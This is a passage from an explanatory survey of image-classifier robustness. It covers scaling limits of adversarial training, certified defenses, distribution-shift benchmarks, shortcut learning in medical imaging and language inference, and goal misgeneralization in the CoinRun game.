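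The comparison between models of similar design is fairer but approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published score for the exact design and used the score of a related one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and changes the others by at most about half a point. The ordinary scores also come from different papers with different training methods, so training on attacks may not explain the whole gap. Theorists disagree about how much of the loss is unavoidable.

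### Whether more computation would solve CIFAR-10

Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost solved CIFAR-10, so the remaining quarter of failures under attack calls for an explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the networks were simply too small or had seen too few images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which combines performance on clean and attacked images:

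L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. With perfectly realistic images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. The first term shrinks slowly as the network grows, and the second shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. Making the network ten times larger removes about 42% of the first term. E doesn't depend on the size of the network or the dataset. Less realistic images raise E and lower B.

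The formula shows where the remaining failures come from. For their best network, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, the three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Most of the loss is in the part that more computation cannot remove, though better images could bring it down to 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy under attack:

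accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This gives a predicted accuracy of 74% for the best network, which scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. With unlimited weights and perfect images, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%.

Getting near that limit would take an impractical amount of computation. The best network used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With perfect images, 10²⁵ operations would give an accuracy of about 86%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would require about 10³⁰ operations, which would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

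The formula correctly predicted the loss on images from two generators not used to fit it, which is good evidence for it within the range tested. The limit is less certain. A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to more of the training runs, has a floor of 0.52, equivalent to about 87%. The estimate of 10³⁰ is rougher still, because the curve is almost flat there and a small change in the constants would change the estimate by several powers of ten. It also assumes today's methods. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to beat the previous record by one point with the same computation and a network less than a third of the size. They could do this because earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data.

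### When the attack changes what people see

The limit near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula, or from some attacked images having no right answer. To find out, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had misled the best network, and then the same images without the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the formula's limit.

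The researchers also asked GPT-4 to label the attacked images. They counted an image as valid only if one person chose the original label with high confidence or at least two of the four labellers chose it at all. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the whole test set. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. One attack had turned a horse into something that people took for a dog.

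So a change of 8/255 per pixel value sometimes changes an image's correct label, which the robustness test assumes stays the same. This is easier on CIFAR-10 than on larger photographs because its 32-by-32-pixel images hold little detail. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The network still trails people by 17 points, but that gap is smaller than the usual score suggests.

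Three colleagues who knew the dataset well are a small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attacks also targeted the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

### What a certificate guarantees

A classifier that scores well under AutoAttack may still fail against a better attack. Certification rules this out for changes below a certain size by proving that none of them can alter the classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the main methods in *Position* and argue that people expect too much of them.

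Some methods calculate the range of values that each layer of a network could produce if the pixels varied within the budget. If the correct label always keeps the highest score, the answer is safe. These methods need special training and a great deal of memory, and they do not work on every design. Randomized smoothing works on almost any network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network label them all and returns the most common label. This answer cannot change as long as the image moves by less than a radius r:

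r = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the change is small compared with the noise, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot shift much. The radius is the smallest change that could, in the worst case, make the runner-up class tie with the winner.

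If the noise has strength 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the winning label gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the certified radius is 0.64 in Euclidean distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of about 3/255 to every pixel value at once. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has far more values, so the same radius covers a change of only about 0.4/255 to each, which is less than one brightness step. Stronger noise can widen the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to label. Each answer also requires running the network many times, and the guarantee has a small chance of error because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

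A certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. A program that labels every image a cat would receive a certificate for every image. If an attacker alters a picture before it reaches the classifier, the wrong label can also be certified. The guarantee covers only the kind of change considered in the proof, so one based on pixel distances is unlikely to cover rotations. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns which changes not to try. They conclude that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security".

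They criticize how people use certificates, but the mathematics is sound. Researchers who know the true labels can count the images that receive both the right label and a large enough radius, and no future attack within that radius will lower the count. A certificate is much less useful to the operator of a deployed system, who does not know the true labels.

### Images built to divide robust classifiers

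Adversarial training and certification both deal with images close to a given image. They do not determine where a network should draw the line between a lion and a dog among images further from any real photograph. Attacks on robust networks sometimes mislead people in the same way, which gave some reason to hope that these networks would draw the line where people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They took the classifiers two at a time and used an image generator to search for pictures that one would confidently classify as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. This produced 1,008 pictures covering eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

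On pictures built to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures were not meaningless to people, since the majority vote of the others who saw a picture predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Agreement between classifiers and people stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

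Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always disagree and people have only two options, so every human answer agrees with exactly one classifier, and the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50%. One of the four could still have agreed with people much more than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's categories scored 86% to 88%, well above all four.

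Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench that had no part in making the pictures, so their results do not have this problem. These models agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The pictures lie far outside the perturbation budget, so adversarial training had not prepared the models for them. The models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

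## Errors on ordinary images from new sources

An image classifier can lose much of its accuracy when its test photographs come from a new source, even if nobody is trying to mislead it. In 2019 researchers released four tests that measure this for ImageNet classifiers. The tests keep ImageNet's labels but change where the images come from or how they look.

### Four tests from 2019

Of the test sets in this section, ImageNet-V2 differs least from the original ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the 10,000 new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best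 model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies. The drop was too large to be chance, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point. It probably didn't come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images for a decade either, because the newest models would then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

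The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how it is measured. Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated it at less than 3.6%, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). When Shankar and colleagues accepted several correct labels per image, models lost less accuracy and people lost almost none, so whatever makes the new images harder for models barely affects people.

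ImageNet-C keeps the old photographs and degrades them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Unlike an attack, this damage is the same for every model. The test compares each model with AlexNet, an early deep network. For each kind of damage:

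corruption error = (model's error rates, summed over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same five)

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 77%. On undamaged photographs its error rate was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50 cut errors by almost half on clean images but by only about a quarter on damaged ones.

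For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects against random backgrounds, in random orientations and from random viewpoints, so a classifier can't rely on chairs usually standing upright on a floor. Most of the objects are centred and unobstructed, which should make them easier to recognise, but accuracy was still 40% to 45% lower than on other tests.

Some of that drop comes from clutter, because ObjectNet's pictures often show several objects while ImageNet's often show one. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that the models had to classify whole scenes, and found a much smaller drop when they were given the object alone. Pose also matters, and *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that networks do worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual position. Many of the hardest pictures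 show a long object end-on or hide an identifying detail, such as the face of a watch.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues searched for unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife photographs. They deleted a picture if either of two ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. They then limited how many pictures could be mistaken for the same thing, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear photographs by hand. The full test has 7,500 images in 200 classes. They chose the classes so that mistakes would be glaring, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle.

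ResNet-50 fails on the ImageNet-A photographs by design, but other networks fail on them too. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The test is good evidence that different networks fail on the same photographs, but poor evidence of how often classifiers fail in ordinary use, since the automatic filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly pictures.

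### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against its accuracy on the original test, the points lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The formula predicts 71.8% for the best model, which scored 72.2%. It cannot hold everywhere, because it gives a negative accuracy to any model that scores below 18% on the old test. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore puts both accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0% and 100%. The scale uses Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function from the certificate formula.

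Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and checked how well a straight line fitted the results on this scale. In the table, a fit (R²) of 1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line.

| Familiar data | New data | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a near-repeat of CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, in each model's worst region | 0.984 |
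| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, simple methods that compare an image with its nearest neighbours in the training set lay on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more images from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

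A toy problem shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, with a flat boundary between them. A classifier's accuracy then depends on how far the centre of each cloud lies from the boundary, compared with the spread of the cloud. Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is exactly this ratio. Now let the new data bring the centres closer to the boundary by a factor α and widen the clouds by a factor γ. The ratio changes by the same factor for every classifier:

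Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scored 90% drops to about 82%, while one that scored 99% drops to about 95%. Miller and colleagues also shift the clouds in a random direction in the new data. Like random noise on a large image, this shift barely changes the accuracy. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead push points straight towards the boundary, and two models with the same ordinary accuracy can then differ greatly in accuracy under attack.

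The pattern also breaks without an attacker. Among models that scored 95% on tissue scans from familiar hospitals, accuracy on scans from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, as the table shows. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, the fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the toy theory, which requires the clouds to keep their shape. The theory covers only linear classifiers and very simple data, so it shows that a line can arise this way, but not whether the lines for real photographs do.

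### Effective robustness

The line makes it possible to separate robustness from general skill. Suppose one model falls from 80% on old images to 75% on new ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points where the first lost five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each model with what the line predicts for it:

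effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy the line predicts from the old images

If the line predicts 60% accuracy and the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

A model can score well on this measure and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each run by its worst answer. On one of their two video tests, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet among ResNet-50 networks, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the others. They were above the line mainly because their accuracy on single frames had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy for them.

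Taori and colleagues examined 204 models, 86 of which used some method meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods did not improve accuracy on unaltered images from new sources, and models that handled artificial damage well were often no better on real variation. Only training on more, and more varied, images helped on several tests, and the gains were small, such as 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. A large number of images did not guarantee a gain, since two networks that used the same 300 million images from Google ended up 1.1 points above the line and 0.2 points below it.

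### What web-scale data changed

CLIP and later models, trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, did much better on the 2019 tests than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The toy theory suggests one reason. A classifier stays on the line when its training gives it no information about the direction in which the new data will move. Pictures from many sources can supply some of that information, for example by showing the same object from many angles.

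CLIP can also classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet learns some patterns that hold only there, and it loses their benefit elsewhere. CLIP has less of this advantage to lose. Miller and colleagues tested the idea by running networks trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images. The gap between their accuracy on the old and new CIFAR-10 images was smaller than the usual line predicts, but it did not disappear, so the new images must also be somewhat harder for current methods. CLIP, without training on CIFAR-10, was slightly above the usual line. When the ImageNet networks received further training on CIFAR-10, their accuracy rose on both sets, but the gap was then as large as the line predicts.

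Broad training helped more with some kinds of images than others. Starting from an ImageNet network moved models to a different line for wildlife camera images but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on many viewpoints helps when a camera is in a new position, but helps much less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

A less flattering explanation for CLIP's results is that its training data already contained the supposedly new conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as ImageNet-C. They also cite work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that tests based on unusual image styles overlap with this collection. If this is the main reason for the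 gains, web-scale models have been trained on more conditions but may be no better at handling new ones. The argument is most convincing for ImageNet-C, because the image faults it tests are so common. It could also apply to ImageNet-A, whose photographs came from public websites, because a web collection might contain those exact pictures.

ImageNet-C no longer separates strong models well. Li and colleagues found that current models average around 60% or more on it even as the damage to the images gets worse, and that the best models have levelled off on a version with 16 broad classes.

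### LAION-C

Li and colleagues then built a test, LAION-C, from six distortions that are too strange to be common on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 images. The strongest versions are meant to reduce either people or a standard model to guessing. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the distance from LAION's images is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so the new distortions seem less familiar than ImageNet-C's.

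For the human baseline, 19 students sat in a dark room and saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. They then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for high scores. They gave 11,400 answers in total. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in the table is not the same person for every distortion. EVA is the model with the highest overall score.

| Accuracy (%) | What the distortion does | EVA | Best person | Average person |
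|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles of the picture with other photographs of similar colour | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much brighter or darker | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
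| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o scored 54.1%, about as well as the best people, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Guessing would score about 6%. These results are strong evidence that the best web-scale models can handle some conditions they have rarely or never seen, so overlap with the training data cannot explain all of their progress.

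EVA's overall lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On mosaics and glitched images, it was about level with the average person and behind the best. The shapes and stickers hide between 62% and 93% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background is still visible, which would be a shortcut even though it produces the right answer. They also suggest that EVA did well because it was trained partly by filling in missing parts of pictures. Covered images may therefore be less new to EVA than they look.

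People and models also get different pictures wrong. Agreement between their errors was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 means people and models fail on exactly the same images. A model that matches human accuracy may therefore still fail on images that a person would get right.

Li and colleagues also trained one network on the distorted images to check that they still contained enough information to classify. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. Training on a distortion can greatly raise scores, so a test like this loses its value once its images enter the training data.

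### Weaknesses found in 2026

Newer audits show that vision-language models still have trouble with simple changes to a picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, asked nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion weights multiple-choice questions about pictures, which they altered in 133 ways. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, the models answered 85% to 91% correctly before any change. Most mild changes cost a point or less, but a few did far more damage:

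| Change to the picture | Average drop on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down picture | 10.3 |

The worst changes stretched the picture unevenly or resampled it, as software does when it enlarges an image, and lowered some models' scores by up to 34 points. Mild frosted-glass blur sometimes hurt these models more than strong blur did, although corruption tests usually assume that stronger damage makes a picture harder. Saxena and colleagues suspect this happens because many vision models cut an image into small patches. Glass blur and stretching rearrange the shapes within each patch, whereas darkening leaves them intact.

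Some of the drops may overstate the problem, because turning a picture over can change the right answer to a question about what is above or to the left of something. The study compares models only with one another, so it does not show how well people would do on the most distorted pictures. It covers fairly small open models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

ImageNet-A is still difficult for some models. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on several tasks. Versions of CLIP with extra adversarial training scored 34% on ImageNet-A, far above DenseNet's 2% in 2019 but below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model, did best overall. The CLIP result agrees with the 2019 study, in which adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Resistance to tiny pixel changes does not seem to carry over to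 unusual but real photographs.

Rephotographing a picture can be enough to cause errors. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet pictures that others had displayed on screens or printed, then photographed under 216 conditions. In the hardest conditions, 44 classifiers averaged below 20% accuracy. Nobody has checked whether people can recognise the objects in these photographs, so the lowest scores may partly reflect unreadable images.

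In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues ranked pictures by how well a classifier handled 18 synthetic distortions of each. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% contained 67% of the failures on photographed screens and 45% of those on photographed prints, compared with 58% and 36% when the pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the originals. Artificial damage can therefore help a tester find the pictures on which a particular model is likely to fail, even though Taori and colleagues had found it a poor guide to which models will cope with real variation.

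## Predictions that rest on incidental cues

A classifier that loses accuracy on images from a new source may have relied on a cue specific to the old source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that relying on such shortcuts explains many failures that look unrelated. Animals do this too. In one maze experiment, researchers found that rats which seemed to tell colours apart surprisingly well were smelling the paint.

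### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and its training set has 500 photographs of each. Grass appears behind 475 of the cows and sand behind 475 of the camels, so the background matches the label 95% of the time.

The animal's shape also predicts the label, but a patch of green is much easier to detect than a cow that may be seen from any angle. Early in training, learning to detect the background therefore lowers the loss fastest. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a general tendency of deep networks to learn the easier feature when it is enough to classify the examples. Once the network has learned the background, only 50 of the 1,000 photographs still produce a large loss, so training does little to improve the detection of shape.

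Suppose that the network nevertheless learns to judge shape correctly 90% of the time, and that its mistakes about shape have nothing to do with the background. The best way to combine two such cues gives each a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right. The background gets 2.94 and the shape 2.20, so the background wins whenever they disagree. In use, the animals turn up on grass and sand equally often, whatever their species:

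| Accuracy (%) | On test photographs like the training set | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95 | 50 |
| Both cues, with the weights above | 95 | 50 |
| Shape only | 90 | 90 |

The network in the middle row does as well as possible on the training data but no better than chance in use, even though it can judge shape correctly 90% of the time. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because following the shortcut scores five points higher there than following shape. If the network could judge shape correctly 98% of the time, shape would get a weight of 3.89 and outweigh the shortcut whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would be 98% both in training and in use. A more capable model can therefore stop following a shortcut without any change in the data, if the shortcut is sometimes wrong.

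### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and set aside images from Indiana for external testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others.

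The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from both combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scores 0.861.

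A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to show where it came from.

In Indiana, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815, well below 0.931. Networks trained on data from one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, so combining the data did not make the detector worse there. To isolate the effect of the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

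| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it seemed to score on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but in both cases where pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the gap between the two scores is too large to be due to chance.

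Detectors for COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way as several published detectors, using 408 positive images from a collection gathered from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

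The researchers then edited X-rays to see which cues mattered. Swapping the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Both effects were much larger than those of moving random patches of the same size. The networks could probably also detect real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

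Newer medical models still encode which hospital an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large models for tissue images, which covered 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more strongly by centre than by biology. The review points out that a model that encodes the centre need not use it for a diagnosis, but the test also linked greater access to such technical cues with more errors when the centre and the label were correlated in training. According to *RoentMod* (2025), models that look for several diseases at once may take another shortcut, treating one finding on a chest X-ray as evidence of another because the two often occurred together in training.

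### Texture and shape

Some cues are part of the object but still lead a classifier astray. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. The researchers gave the same pictures to networks trained on ImageNet and computed:

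shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and AlexNet 42.9%. To the networks, a cat with elephant skin was usually an elephant. (The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, and a substantial share of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike.)

A network can do well on ImageNet without learning much about shape. With five guesses per image, a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on these pictures, it reached 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79%, and its shape bias rose to 81%. It also handled most unfamiliar distortions better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, though not blur.

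*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) objects that the method used to make the conflicting pictures can copy outlines along with the texture, so some "texture" answers may be responses to shape. This makes the exact percentages doubtful, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points between people and ResNet-50.

### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The baker was thanked by the pilot" does not imply "The baker thanked the pilot", although the second sentence uses only words from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it.

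Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. The pairs cover three versions of the shortcut. In the broadest, all the words of the second sentence appear somewhere in the first. In the next, those words appear as an unbroken sequence, like "the pilot slept" in "The baker near the pilot slept". In the narrowest, the sequence is also a complete clause, as in "If the pilot slept, the baker left".

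BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the rule works. Where the rule fails, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions, while guessing would give 50%. Sentence difficulty does not explain this pattern, because online workers scored 76% overall and did about equally well on both halves, and people with linguistics training scored 97%.

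BERT probably encoded the grammatical information it needed. In other tests it could distinguish the subject of a sentence from the object, yet it misclassified every HANS pair in which the two simply swapped places. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to MNLI, because training on it did too little to make the model use that information.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what an agent pursues. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, so getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

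When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies, so it had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, but the training levels did not show whether the reward was for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level.

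An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can take a whole series of unwanted actions, rather than making isolated mistakes like a poor image classifier. In CoinRun, the only harm is that the agent misses the coin.

### What the remedies achieved

Varied training data makes the shortcut less reliable. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin after further practice in the changed levels, where it received no reward.

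McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's scores rose to 100% on all three versions. The gains carried over unevenly to sentence types they had left out. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where the first sentence does imply the second, probably because the added passives had mostly taught it the opposite answer, replacing one shortcut with another. On a separate test of comparisons, its accuracy on the hard cases rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

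Another remedy is to train for the worst-off group. The photographs of cows and camels form four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. A classifier that uses only the background gets every picture right in the two large groups and every picture wrong in the two small ones. One that uses only shape gets 90% in each. Training then minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

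min over θ of max over g of E [ L(f_θ(x), y) | group g ]

This favours shape, but developers have to know which cue to group by. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several ways of weakening shortcuts in language models. One method, which combines group weights with a correction for the shortcut, raised BERT's overall HANS score from 52% to 65%. On the three sets of pairs where the rule fails, BERT's scores rose from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19% and from 5% to 35%. The last two are still worse than guessing.

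Developers can also try to remove the cue from the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that one filter for tissue images lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But a filter may also remove real medical information, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how severe the disease is.

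Tests at outside hospitals exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 shortcuts, but such tests miss cues that appear at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a detector may learn to rely on the tube. Zech and colleagues note that it could then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated. An outside test would not reveal this if most of its patients had already been treated, which is why DeGrave and colleagues recommend also checking which parts of an image a model uses.

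### Which shortcuts larger models have outgrown

Large language models still rely on word overlap, but less than earlier models did. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several chat models on HANS questions without worked examples. The table shows their accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule fails, alongside McCoy's result for BERT.

| Accuracy (%) | Words in any order | Unbroken sequence | Complete clause |
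|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 13 billion weights | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 70 billion weights | 41 | 54 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 74 | 80 |

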